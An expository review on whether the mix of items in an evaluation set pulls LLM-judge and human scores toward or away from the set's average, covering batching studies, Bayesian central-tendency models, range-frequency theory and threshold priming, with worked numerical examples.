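# Does the mix of items in an evaluation set pull individual scores toward the set's average?

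## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

An evaluation set is a collection of test items that researchers use to measure an AI system or the quality of its output. An item is one thing to answer or score, such as an exam question, a student's essay, a chatbot's reply, or a red-teaming prompt (a request written to find out whether a model will do something harmful). Each item gets a score, which may be a number on a scale, a grade such as "partially correct", or a yes or no. For most of the history of testing, people gave these scores. Large language models (LLMs) now give many of them, and researchers call a model in that role an LLM judge.

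The question is whether the composition of an evaluation set changes the scores of individual items and, if so, in which direction. Composition means which items the set contains, and so its average, its range and how its values are distributed. Readers usually assume that a reply scored 8 out of 10 would have earned 8 whichever other replies the judge had been reading. To test this, scores given within a set are compared with isolated scores, which the model gives when each item appears alone in a prompt with no earlier conversation.

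### Where the other items can get in

Evaluators often put several questions to a model in one conversation, so the model gives its fifth answer with the first four questions and answers still in its input. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) describe a software package that can give a model a questionnaire in three ways: one question after another in a single conversation, all questions in one prompt, or each question in a new context. They had ten models play 7,530 respondents to an American election survey and rate their feelings toward social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, putting all 16 questions in one prompt brought the distribution of answers within demographic groups about 8% closer to that of the real respondents than asking each question in a new context, while the error on individual respondents barely changed. The single prompt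 is also appealing because it took one call and 723 input tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 16 calls and 4,288 tokens for separate questions.

People who use a model as a judge may also save effort by putting several items in one prompt, called a batch, and asking for all the scores in one response. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give an example in *Judged in Company*. A pupil had answered a biology question correctly, in nearly the words of the reference answer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, graded the answer "correct" when it was the only one in the prompt. In two random batches of 25 answers the model graded it "partial", and in a third batch "correct" again, each time with high confidence. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction did not change the verdict in the first batch. Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if an item's verdict depends neither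 on the other items in the prompt nor on its position among them, so Qwen3-4B was not separable here.

The problem can also arise when a judge sees items one after another, as an examiner does when marking a pile of essays. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a model screening research abstracts this way. A researcher uploaded a file of about 100 records, typed only "next" between successive groups, and let the model decide on all of them within one conversation. The problem can arise even with a single item if the judge scores it on several criteria. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which models rated one business venture on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one form with ten fields. The ratings differed between the two formats, mostly by small to moderate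 amounts.

Finally, the mix of items can affect scores after the judge has finished scoring. A teacher who grades on a curve changes each pupil's mark based on everyone else's, and a statistician may apply shrinkage, which deliberately moves a noisy score toward a group average. Both are possible even if the judge never saw two items together. The mix can also affect the statistics readers use to decide how far to trust a set of scores. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examined a reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the responses. In simulation, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the responses differed in quality, and the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. No individual score moved because of the other items, but a reader who took the coefficient as a property of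 the judge would have concluded that the judge was worthless in one set and tolerable in another.

### What happens when every item stands alone

Suppose an evaluator runs each item in a fresh prompt, has a judge score each response in another fresh prompt, and keeps the models unchanged, with no memory between conversations. The other items then cannot affect an item's raw response or raw score. A language model's output depends on its weights, the text it receives and the randomness in sampling, and none of these depends on the other items in the set.

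Servers process many requests at the same time, which produces tiny rounding differences. When Xie and Alanwar ran the same prompts one at a time, 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on their two harder tasks changed. There is no obvious reason for rounding to move scores toward a set's average, so this counts as noise. The requirement that the model be unchanged matters more. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that essay scores fell by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale from one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the next. An evaluator who scored half a set before such an update and half after it would see a large difference unrelated to the set's composition.

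Even when each item is scored in a separate request, the set's composition can affect scores indirectly, for example through the examples an evaluator puts in the prompt. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) asked models to score clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment on a scale from 0 to 5, with one drawing to score per request. When they added 30 scored sample drawings to the prompt, GPT-5 gave the full 5 to 52% of top-quality drawings, up from 22% without the samples. Zhang and colleagues chose five samples for each score level. If an evaluator instead drew the samples from the set under test, in whatever proportions it had, the set's mix of items could influence every score.

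The set's mix can also affect scores through the rubric, which is probably easier to overlook. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people revise their grading criteria as they look at a model's outputs, much as teachers update a marking scheme when they notice common mistakes. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) turns this into a method, with software that helps users build scoring rules by comparing items within a score group and across groups. This is a sensible way for users to find out what they care about, but a rule written to separate the good answers from the bad ones in one set might have come out differently in a set of better answers. The judge then applies that rule to every item, even if it scores each one in a fresh prompt.

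A score given to an item graded alone can also be wrong. Xie and Alanwar looked at items on which a model's single-item decision differed from its majority decision over fifteen random batches. On those items, the majority decision matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. They conclude that single-item grading is "no privileged context". This report uses it as a reference because it is the only condition in which the other items are absent.

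### Assimilation and contrast

Assimilation is a shift of an item's score toward the average of the items around it. Contrast is a shift away from that average. The simplest way to put numbers on them is

score in the set = isolated score + *w* × (set average − isolated score),

where *w* is the weight that the set's average receives. Take an item that scores 8 alone, and let *w* be a quarter. In a set averaging 5 the item drops to 7.25, and in a set averaging 9 it rises to 8.25. Contrast reverses both shifts: with *w* at minus a quarter, the same item gets 8.75 among the weak items and 7.75 among the strong ones. If *w* is zero, the average has no effect.

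The formula is a simplification. A judge may not apply the same weight to every item, and its scores may be influenced by the extremes or the last item read rather than by the average. The "items around it" also depend on how the judge reads the set. If it reads a thousand items in batches of 25, any pull would be toward the batch's average, which only roughly matches the set's average.

Comparing an item's score when it is evaluated alone, with items that have a low average score, and with items that have a high average score would settle the direction of the effect. Reshuffling items into new random batches can show that the other items affect a score. It reveals much less about whether they pull the score toward the batch average, because random batches tend to have similar averages and reshuffling also changes the order. Scores may depend on the other items without shifting in a consistent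 direction.

### Patterns that look the same

A high score can fall for reasons other than the set's average. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, it would also fall under a pull toward the midpoint, 5, as strong as the pull just described, or if the judge took 0.75 off every score.

| What acts on the score | Scores 8 alone, set averages 5 | Scores 8 alone, set averages 9 | Scores 2 alone, set averages 5 | Scores 2 alone, set averages 9 |
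|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull toward the set's average | 7.25 | 8.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Pull toward the scale's midpoint | 7.25 | 7.25 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Uniform shift of −0.75 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Contrast with the set's average | 8.75 | 7.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

In the set averaging 5, the strong item scores 7.25 in three of the four rows, so an analyst can't tell those three apart from that item alone. The weak item's score distinguishes the uniform shift from the other two. To tell a pull toward the set's average from a pull toward the scale's midpoint, the analyst needs a set whose average is not at the midpoint.

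A pull toward the midpoint of the scale is easy to mistake for a pull toward the set's average when the two coincide. Zhang and colleagues built a test set with about 100 clock drawings at each of the six levels, so its average is about 2.5, which is also the midpoint of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. The other drawings could not have caused this assimilation-like pattern, because each request contained a single drawing and no scored examples.

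A fixed pull can also draw scores toward a point far from the middle of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that judges bunch their scores near the top, often giving the better of two responses more than 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. Such a habit would raise nearly every score in a set of mediocre responses, whatever the set's average.

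If every score is pulled toward the set's average with the same weight, the average stays the same, because the items below it gain what the items above it lose. If the average moves, something else is affecting the scores, either instead of this pull or in addition to it. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had models decide which studies belonged in five literature reviews, one study at a time or in batches of 20. In the four reviews where at most 17.4% of the studies were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama-3.3-70B included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the one review where 53% were relevant, batching lowered that share by 25.3 points. This resembles a pull toward some intermediate proportion of inclusions more than toward each review's own proportion. But yes-or-no decisions do not follow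 the constant-weight formula exactly, and Hida and colleagues call the result an observed pattern rather than an established mechanism, since it rests on a single balanced review.

Uniform shifts can be large. Sunkavalli had twelve models score the same 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below. All twelve still correlated about equally with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

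Regression to the mean is harder to see, because it can happen without any score being pulled. When scores are noisy, items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again. Some of the top scorers in any set had good luck the first time, and the luck does not repeat. If someone picks the items that scored highest in isolation, reruns them in a batch and finds lower scores, the batch may not have caused the drop. With the right amount of noise, regression alone would produce a drop of the same size as assimilation would.

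Sunkavalli had this problem with the Brazilian essays. When he grouped them by human score, the models averaged 62 points above the humans on the weakest fifth and 216 below on the strongest. The models seemed to compress the scale severely, but human scores contain errors too, and grouping by them creates such a pattern on its own. Sunkavalli therefore used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored independently. He grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the models with the second's, whose errors had not affected the grouping. The compression remained in two of the sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the last. At least part of the original pattern may well have been an artefact of the grouping.

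### Why unchanged accuracy settles little

Evaluators who check their judges against human labels often would not notice damage from batching. Assimilation with a constant weight below one keeps the items of a set in the same order, so it does not change a measure that depends only on ranking within the set. It does change decisions at a fixed cut-off. With a pass mark of 7.5, the item that scores 8 alone would pass, but it fails in the set averaging 5.

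Accuracy at the cut-off has a different weakness, since it counts errors but ignores which items they fall on. Suppose a judge gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong when it sees the items alone, and 30 wrong when it sees them in batches. Accuracy is 70% both times, but the number of changed decisions can range from 0, if the same 30 items are wrong, to 60, if no item is wrong both times. Xie and Alanwar prove that, in general, the flip rate (the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions) equals the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of items that are wrong in both.

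In the experiments, five models judged the harmfulness of social-media comments and graded short answers. Moving the same items into new random batches changed 11 to 22% of the decisions, while trivial changes such as renaming the items' labels changed 4.2 to 8.4%. Yet a standard measure of how well the scores rank positive items above negative ones differed by no more than 0.033 from its value when the models scored each item alone.

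Overall performance can improve even when most of the decisions that change go from right to wrong. In one review that Hida and colleagues studied, batching raised Llama's F2-score, which penalises missed studies more than false inclusions, from 0.37 to 0.46. Of the decisions that changed, 29 went from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong.

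## Why judges estimate toward the middle of what they have seen

The best reason to expect assimilation comes from experiments in which people estimate simple quantities, such as the size of a square or the length of a pause. People tend to overestimate quantities that are small relative to the rest of the series and underestimate those that are large relative to it. This is called the central tendency effect. Many psychologists also call it "regression to the mean", but it is a real shift in people's judgements, unlike the statistical artefact of that name.

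### Hollingworth's squares

Early researchers on time perception noticed that people judged one duration about correctly but overestimated shorter ones and underestimated longer ones. Several thought this "indifference point" was a constant of the human body and tried to link it to the pulse, breathing or the swing of the leg. Hollingworth (1910), in *Central Tendency of Judgment*, argued that the point changes with the series of stimuli being judged.

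Hollingworth had already found this when people reproduced arm movements, but habits of movement might have contributed to that result, so he turned to a task without any movement to reproduce. A student looked at a square of grey card for five seconds, rested for five, and then picked the matching square from 30 on the wall. The first series had five squares, with sides of 3 to 7 cm, and each appeared three times in random order. He then dropped the smallest square, added the next larger one, and continued this way through ten series, up to 40 cm.

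The 7 cm square was the largest in the first series, and the ten students' matches for it were on average 0.21 cm too small. In the fifth series it was the smallest, and their matches were 0.31 cm too large. The students overestimated most squares, so Hollingworth treated the error on a square when it was in the middle of its series as its normal error. Allowing for that, matches were too small when a square was among the larger ones in its series and too large when it was among the smaller ones, with four exceptions in 24 comparisons. When he reprinted the article in *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (1913), he also listed a finding from the arm movements that people made no considerable constant error when they judged a magnitude outside any series.

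Because the series always climbed, the squares behind these comparisons, those from 7 to 20 cm, each began as the largest in a series and ended as the smallest. A general drift toward larger matches over the session would have produced much the same results. A second experiment, with six students, helps a little to separate the two explanations. Hollingworth kept the small squares in the series as he added larger ones. Errors on the 5 cm square rose from 0.08 to 1.08 cm, as expected from a pull toward a rising average. But errors on the 20 cm square fell from 2.63 to 1.57 cm between the fifth series and the ninth, which is evidence against a general upward drift. The fall is also hard to reconcile with a simple pull toward the average, because the average of all the squares shown so far rose from about 7.6 to 10.8 cm over the same stretch. Hollingworth attributed the fall to the students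 growing more used to the small squares, but that explains it only if the pull strengthened faster than the average rose.

He was sure that the effect was "just the reverse" of contrast, but he had no explanation for it.

### Why the pull can reduce error

*Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing* notes that older theories, such as the idea that memories of different durations mix, did not predict quantitatively what makes the pull toward the middle stronger or weaker. More recent work makes such predictions by treating the judge as a Bayesian observer, who combines what they perceive now with what earlier items lead them to expect.

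Suppose the judge's reading of an item, the measurement, equals the item's true value plus random noise. Suppose also that the true values of the items in the set follow a bell curve around their average. The plausibility of any candidate true value *v* is then the product of two bell curves, one centred on the measurement and the other on the past average. The product peaks where the two pulls balance:

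(measurement − *v*) / noise variance = (*v* − past average) / variance of past items.

Solving for *v* gives

estimate = (1 − *w*) × measurement + *w* × past average,

where *w* is the precision of the past items divided by the sum of their precision and the measurement's precision. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisy measurement has low precision, and so does a widely scattered set. This is the assimilation formula from the previous section, with the measurement in place of the isolated score. Here, though, *w* is no longer a free number, since the noise and the spread of the set determine it.

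Suppose an item measures 8 in a set with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the precisions are 1 for the measurement and 0.25 for the past, *w* is 0.2, and the estimate is 7.4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the two precisions are equal and the estimate drops to 6.5. Narrowing the set has the same effect as adding noise. If the noise and the set both have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is again 6.5. So the pull toward the average should grow as items get harder to judge and as the set gets more uniform.

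Estimating toward the middle is sensible because it lowers a judge's average error. With noise of 2 and a spread of 2, a judge who reports each measurement unchanged has an average squared error of 4, and one who uses the formula has an average squared error of 2. The formula helps with items near the average but hurts with items far from it. For an item whose true value is 6, the expected squared error falls from 4 to 1.25. For an item whose true value is 9, the estimates average 7 and the expected squared error rises from 4 to 5. A judge can therefore be as accurate as possible on the set as a whole and still do worse on its most unusual items than if they had reported the measurements unchanged, and in many evaluations those are the items people are looking for.

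The formula also implies that a score given to an item on its own can be pulled toward expectations the judge has from earlier life or from training. Putting the item in a set changes what the score is pulled toward, and perhaps how strongly. Because *w* lies between zero and one, this mechanism can only produce assimilation, so any contrast must have another cause.

### People reproducing times and distances

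Jazayeri and Shadlen (2010), in *Temporal context calibrates interval timing*, had six people watch two flashes and then press a key when the interval between them had passed again. They used three sets of eleven intervals, which ran from 494 to 847 milliseconds, from 671 to 1,023 and from 847 to 1,200. An interval of 847 milliseconds was the longest in one set, the middle one in another and the shortest in the third. Each person practised on a set, typically for about 500 trials, before the main data collection. The order of the sets varied at random between people, which removes the problem with Hollingworth's ever-rising series.

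Everyone's reproductions leaned toward the average of the current set, so people reproduced the same interval differently depending on the set. People's timing gets less precise in proportion to the length of the interval, so the experiment also tested the prediction about noise. As predicted, the pull was stronger in the sets with longer intervals, and within a set it was stronger at the longest interval than at the shortest.

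Jazayeri and Shadlen then compared three models of how people make these estimates, each with two adjustable numbers, one for noise in measuring the interval and one for noise in pressing the key. A model that ignored the set could not produce the shifts. A model that chose the single most probable interval produced too little bias and too much scatter. A model that averaged over all the possible intervals, weighted by their probability, which minimises squared error, best matched all six people. When fitted only to the short and long sets, it described the middle set just as well.

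In this experiment, a spot turned green when a person's response was accurate enough, which happened about half the time. Jazayeri and Shadlen did not think this feedback encouraged the averaging strategy, but could not rule out some influence.

That worry is smaller for the experiment in *Iterative Bayesian Estimation as an Explanation for Range and Regression Effects* (Petzschner and Glasauer, 2011), because participants got feedback only in the 20 training trials at the start of each session and not in the 180 test trials. Fourteen people used a joystick to travel across a virtual desert until the program stopped them, then tried to travel the same distance again. The speed changed at random between the two trips, so they couldn't solve the task by counting seconds. The distances ranged from 1 to 10 virtual metres in one session, 5 to 14 in another and 10 to 19 in a third. In separate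 sessions, the same people reproduced turns of 10 to 100, 50 to 140 and 90 to 180 degrees.

Again the responses leaned toward the centre of each range. When the same distance occurred in more than one range, the range had a statistically significant effect on the estimates of 11 of the 14 people. The same comparison for angles showed a significant effect for all 14.

The experiment also provides an estimate of how strong the pull is. *Magnitude estimation in humans* (Petzschner, 2012), a doctoral thesis that reprints the article, reports a fitted weight on past items of 0.40 for both distances and angles when the model used the average of each range. Individual weights ranged from 0.14 to 0.62. The model applies the weights to the logarithms of the distances because people's sense of distance seems to work roughly in ratios. Ignoring a small correction term, a weight of 0.40 means that a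 person would reproduce 10 metres as about 7.9 metres in the short range, where the average is 5.5 metres, and as about 11.6 metres in the long range, where the average is 14.5 metres.

These experiments are weaker evidence for the prediction about narrow sets. Both shifted the range but kept its width the same in milliseconds, metres or degrees, so neither isolates the effect of making a set more uniform around a fixed average. Petzschner mentions an older finding that seems to contradict the prediction. Across 24 kinds of magnitude, people's responses rose less steeply with the stimulus where researchers had tested a wider range, whereas the Bayesian formula predicts a steeper rise. But that finding compares different magnitudes, such as brightness and loudness, and it may reflect how people spread their answers over a range rather than how they estimate. In a later review, *A Bayesian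 perspective on magnitude estimation*, Petzschner, Glasauer and Stephan (2015) argue that one Bayesian framework can explain range effects, the pull toward the middle and the influence of the previous trial. Perhaps it can, but the effect of width alone still seems to merit a direct test.

### Two other ways to end up near the middle

People may avoid the ends of a scale. A judge who dislikes giving 0 or 10 will overrate the worst items and underrate the best, even without remembering any other items. A judge without that dislike still can't score an item that deserves a 10 too high, so random errors on such items lower their average score. Mullally (1967), in *The Effects of Exposure Time on the Error of Central Tendency*, concluded that how the experiment's stimulus and response scales were built appeared to account for most of the central tendency in her data.

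Reluctance to use the ends of a scale does not easily explain the experiments above. Hollingworth's students always chose from the same 30 squares, so a reluctance to use the ends of the wall would have affected the 7 cm square in the same way in every series. Pressing a key after some interval involves no scale with a top and bottom. But avoidance of the ends remains a serious possibility for a language model that gives scores from 0 to 10.

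Carry-over from the last trial is harder to dismiss. Suppose a judge has no idea of the set's average but moves every estimate a fifth of the way toward the preceding item. The judge would estimate an item worth 8 as 7 after an item worth 3, and as 8.2 after one worth 9. If the order is random, the preceding item's value will, on average, roughly equal the set's average. In a set averaging 5, the judge's estimates for the item worth 8 will therefore average about 7.4 over many trials, just as they would if the judge moved each estimate a fifth of the way toward the set's average.

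Good evidence suggests that earlier items influence later judgments. In *Temporal Context Influences the Perceived Duration of Everyday Actions* (Schlichting, Damsma and colleagues, 2018), people watched animated clips of a person doing everyday things and then tried to reproduce how long the main action took. The duration of the previous action influenced their estimate of the current one.

Petzschner and Glasauer built this possibility into a second version of their model. The observer keeps a running expectation instead of a fixed average and shifts it toward each new measurement, so recent items count for more than old ones. The fitted weight on past items was 0.34 for distances and 0.33 for angles. Both versions explained 97 to 98% of the variation in the group's average responses, and their fits to individual people did not differ significantly. Petzschner and Glasauer reasonably preferred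 the running version because it estimates the average from the items instead of being given it, and because it reproduced some small variations that the fixed version missed. But the fits do not show whether people kept a stable picture of the set or mostly remembered the last few items. This matters to an evaluator because shuffling the items would turn short-term carry-over into something closer to random noise on each score, but would not remove a pull toward a stable average.

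### Language models as estimators

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave language models tasks of the same kind. In their benchmark, BayesBench, a model estimates where a marker sits on a line, how long one line is relative to another, how far apart the ends of a winding path are, and how long a conversation lasted, given its transcript. The first three tasks come as text, an image or both. Each task has a short, a medium and a long range of true values, and the ranges overlap. The nine models included GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama-4 Maverick from Meta, and smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B from Google DeepMind.

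A model accessed through an API retains nothing between requests, so Ma and colleagues included in each prompt a rolling history of earlier items and the model's answers to them.

They then fitted three observer models to the answers. A linear observer's answers are a straight-line function of the true values. A static Bayesian observer averages each item with a fixed expectation, as in the formula above. A sequential observer starts from its latest estimate and moves part of the way toward each new item. If it starts at 5, reads 8 and moves 70% of the way, it answers 7.1. A second reading of 8 brings it to about 7.7.

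In one plotted experiment, Llama-4 Maverick's answers about line ratios lean toward the centre of the range, much as human answers do. But a good fit of the static Bayesian observer is weak evidence that the model uses the history. With a past average of 5 and a *w* of 0.4, the observer's formula becomes 0.6 × measurement + 2, which is a straight line. A model that compressed all its answers around 5 regardless of the history would produce the same line.

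Ma and colleagues recognised this, so they tested whether the weight on past items changes when it should. They changed the experiment in five ways: telling the model that its data were noisy, stating the range of ten earlier observations, blurring the images by a constant amount, blurring them more and more, or lengthening the history to 20 trials. Each change should make a Bayesian observer rely more on the past. A model scored +1 if its fitted weight on past items rose or stayed the same, and −1 if it fell. It scored 0 if the weight exceeded 0.9, because it was then nearly ignoring the current item.

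The maximum total over the three tasks with images was 15. All nine models had positive totals, from 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini. Llama-4 Maverick scored 10.9, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored between 6 and 7. If weights had risen and fallen at random, the totals should have scattered around zero, so the results suggest a real effect. But the score counts only the direction of a change, and a weight that didn't move at all counts in the model's favour. One of the five changes also told the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a higher weight in that condition may show only that the model followed instructions. The paper reports these scores but not the fitted weights, so the models can't be compared directly with the human figures of 0.33 to 0.40.

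The results with misleading ranges are more informative for evaluators. The prompt stated a range, for instance that ten earlier values had fallen between 0.1 and 0.3, and when Ma and colleagues deliberately made it misleading, the models' errors generally increased. With a range in the prompt, the sequential observer also described the answers much less well, as if the models were relying on the stated range instead of the history. The items had not changed, so information about other items was enough to move the answers, even when it was false. People respond to such statements too. In another experiment in the thesis, Petzschner found that a verbal cue about the coming distance changed how people reproduced it. An evaluator who tells an LLM judge that most responses in a set are poor may be giving it a low score to estimate toward before it has read any of them.

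The formula requires weighing information by its reliability, but the models did not always do this. In the line-ratio task, many of them relied less on the image when it was blurred. But GPT-5 Mini solved the path task almost perfectly from text alone, with about 1% of the error it would have made by always guessing the middle of the range, compared with about 20% from images alone. Given both, it should have almost ignored the image, yet the image still affected its answers.

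Near-perfect performance also hides the mechanism, because when the noise is close to zero, so is *w*, and a Bayesian observer looks the same as one that just reports what it sees. Ma and colleagues found stronger evidence of Bayesian behaviour with images than with text. This loosely fits the theory, since most models were less accurate with images except in the path task. They also switched off extended reasoning where they could and set it to the lowest level for GPT-5 Mini, so their results may not apply to a judge that works through a problem before answering. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model that reads these lines and paths without error should show no pull toward the average on them.

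Such a model's estimates of how good an essay is or how harmful a reply is could still be uncertain. These qualities can't be measured directly, and two careful graders often disagree about them. BayesBench does not test whether the Bayesian account carries over from lengths and distances to these judgements. If it does, seeing other items should barely change an LLM judge's scores for obviously excellent or obviously dangerous responses, and should change its scores for borderline ones the most. This assumes that the score estimates something about the item itself. If the score instead expresses the item's position relative to the others, as in range-frequency theory, a decent answer may well score higher when surrounded by bad ones.

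## Why judges also rate items against the rest of the set

A ten-minute wait is long for a lift and short for a hospital appointment, because "long" only has meaning in comparison with other waits. "Harmful" and "excellent" also depend on comparison, as do the numbers that stand for such words on a rating scale. A judge therefore needs something to compare each item with, and the rest of the set is readily available. This comparison usually pushes scores away from the set's average, an effect called contrast, whereas the Bayesian observer's scores move toward it.

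### Range and rank

Harry Helson proposed that people judge an item by its distance from a kind of running average of what they have met before. Experiments that contradicted this led the psychologist Allen Parducci to develop range-frequency theory, which he set out in *Category Judgment: A Range-Frequency Model* (1965). According to this theory, people compromise between two rules. The range rule is to divide the distance between the smallest and the largest item into equal parts, one for each category on the scale. The frequency rule is to use every category equally often.

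In symbols, with ranks counted from the lowest item upward:

range value = (item − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

frequency value = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

judgement = *w* × range value + (1 − *w*) × frequency value

Here *w* is the weight on the range rule, not the weight on the set's average as in the assimilation formula. In experiments, *w* tends to be about 0.5. It is higher when the presentation draws attention to the ends of the range, and lower when the presentation draws attention to how often items occur or how they are spaced.

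Suppose a judge rates how severe some harmful replies are, and one of them has a true severity of 5. With *w* at 0.5, its rating depends on the company it keeps:

| Severities in the set | Average | Range value of the 5 | Frequency value of the 5 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
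| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 6.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The sets in the top two rows have the same range. When the average rises from 4 to 6, the rating of the 5 drops from 0.65 to 0.35, or from 6.5 to 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. A judge who moved every score a quarter of the way toward the average would instead have raised its rating, from 4.75 in the milder set to 5.25 in the harsher one.

The bottom two rows show the effect of widening the range. If the worst reply in the set 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 goes from 6 to 9, the rating of the 5 falls from 0.80 to 0.65, although it is still the second most severe reply. If the mildest reply in the set 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 drops from 4 to 1, the rating of the 5 rises from 0.20 to 0.35. Widening the range also brings the ratings of the items in between closer together. The gap between the 4 and the 5 is 0.20 when the worst reply is a 6 and about 0.16 when it is a 9.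 So a single shocking reply in a red-teaming set could make the moderately harmful ones look milder and more alike.

The set's average has no separate effect on an item's rating. Replacing the 2 and the 3 in the first set with two more 4s raises the average to 4.5, but the 5 keeps its rank, its range and its rating of 0.65. Making another item more severe either lowers the rating of the 5, by changing its rank or moving one end of the range, or leaves it unchanged.

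The theory also implies that ratings understate the differences between whole sets. Frequency values are rescaled ranks, so they average 0.5 in every set, mild or severe. Only the range rule reflects how bad a set is overall. In the first two rows of the table, the true averages differ by a quarter of the range, but the average ratings differ by only half that much. If such a judge rated two chatbots' replies in two separate sets, an evaluator would see about half of the real difference between them.

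The formula is undefined for an item on its own, because both fractions become zero divided by zero. A person rating a single item has to supply the range from memory or imagination. Marsh and Parducci (1978), in *Natural Anchoring at the Neutral Point of Category Rating Scales*, had people play a mock gambling game with wins of up to $200 and losses of up to $100. Players rated the largest win "very, very satisfying" but the largest loss only "moderately dissatisfying", as if they were comparing it with a $200 loss that the game did not contain. A language model that scores one item in a fresh prompt presumably has to supply the range in a similar way, from the rubric and its training.

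### Does the item look different, or only the label?

Psychologists disagree about whether the other items make an item seem larger or smaller, or whether the judge perceives it as before and only stretches or shifts the scale to fit the set. Parducci leaned toward the first view. He thought that people experience the relative judgement itself and simply report it when they give a category rating. In support, he pointed out that people who make up their own categories follow the same principles as people who have to use prescribed ones.

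Parducci considered people who sort 25 squares of five sizes into five categories, from "very small" to "very large". The smallest size appears ten times, the next seven times, and the larger sizes four, two and two times. Under the frequency rule, each category gets five squares, so half of the smallest squares end up in category 2, and the second-smallest size averages 3.29. If the sizes are evenly spaced, the range rule would put that second-smallest size in category 2. The many small squares therefore raise the ratings of larger ones, which is a contrast effect.

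When Hollingworth's students matched a 7 cm square, their matches grew if the square appeared among bigger ones. If it had really looked smaller among them, we would expect the matches to shrink. It seems possible, then, that the same person would call a 7 cm square "very small" and still choose a match that is too big. This favours the idea that comparison mainly affects the label, although Hollingworth's students weren't asked for labels.

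Other evidence suggests that more than the label changes. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments in which changing how often blue stimuli appeared shifted the boundary of what people called blue. This resembles prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as clear examples of it become rare. Range-frequency theory predicted the size and timing of the shift, but so did a rival theory about how people set decision criteria. Because the shift alone could not distinguish between the two theories, the researchers also had people judge how similar the stimuli were, without naming any category, and computed a map in which similar stimuli lie close together. The map differed when 90% of the stimuli belonged to one category from when the two categories were equally common. A change only in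 how people used the word "blue" would not alter the map, though similarity judgements may also depend on comparison.

*How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* examined the values that people recalled after seeing a set of products. Earlier research had found that people's evaluations of such values, such as how expensive something is, follow range-frequency theory. The recalled numbers instead fitted a model in which comparing values distorts them in memory, so that what people remember depends on how densely the other values are packed within the range. Because people recalled numbers rather than choosing category labels, the set again affected something other than their choice of words.

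The dispute matters to evaluators because a shift in how judges use the scale is easier to correct than a change in how they perceive each item. In Parducci's formula, a more severe item always gets a higher judgement than a less severe one in the same set. Because the order is preserved, a few items with known scores could in principle show how the scale has shifted. If the set changes how judges perceive each item, some items may shift more than others in ways that adjusting the scale can't undo.

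### Relevance scores after good and bad documents

Researchers who compare search engines usually pay people, called relevance assessors, to grade how well documents answer queries. Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, found that assessors who started with documents of low relevance gave later documents higher grades than assessors who started with moderately or highly relevant ones. The early documents seemed to set a threshold for the later ones, an effect called threshold priming.

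Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, looked for the same effect in language models. They took ten queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", from a collection of web passages that human assessors had graded from 0 to 3. In each trial they randomly picked four or eight target passages with a human grade of 2. They put the targets after passages graded 3 in one prompt and after passages graded 0 in another, and the model scored each batch in one response. They ran 20 trials for each query. The targets were identical and in the same positions in both prompts, so any difference in their scores had to come from the passages before them or from any randomness left at the models' most predictable setting.

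The paper gives average scores for each query. Averaged again over the ten queries, the targets scored higher after irrelevant passages than after highly relevant ones by the following amounts:

| Model | 4 earlier passages, 4 targets | 4 earlier passages, 8 targets | 8 earlier passages, 8 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
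| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

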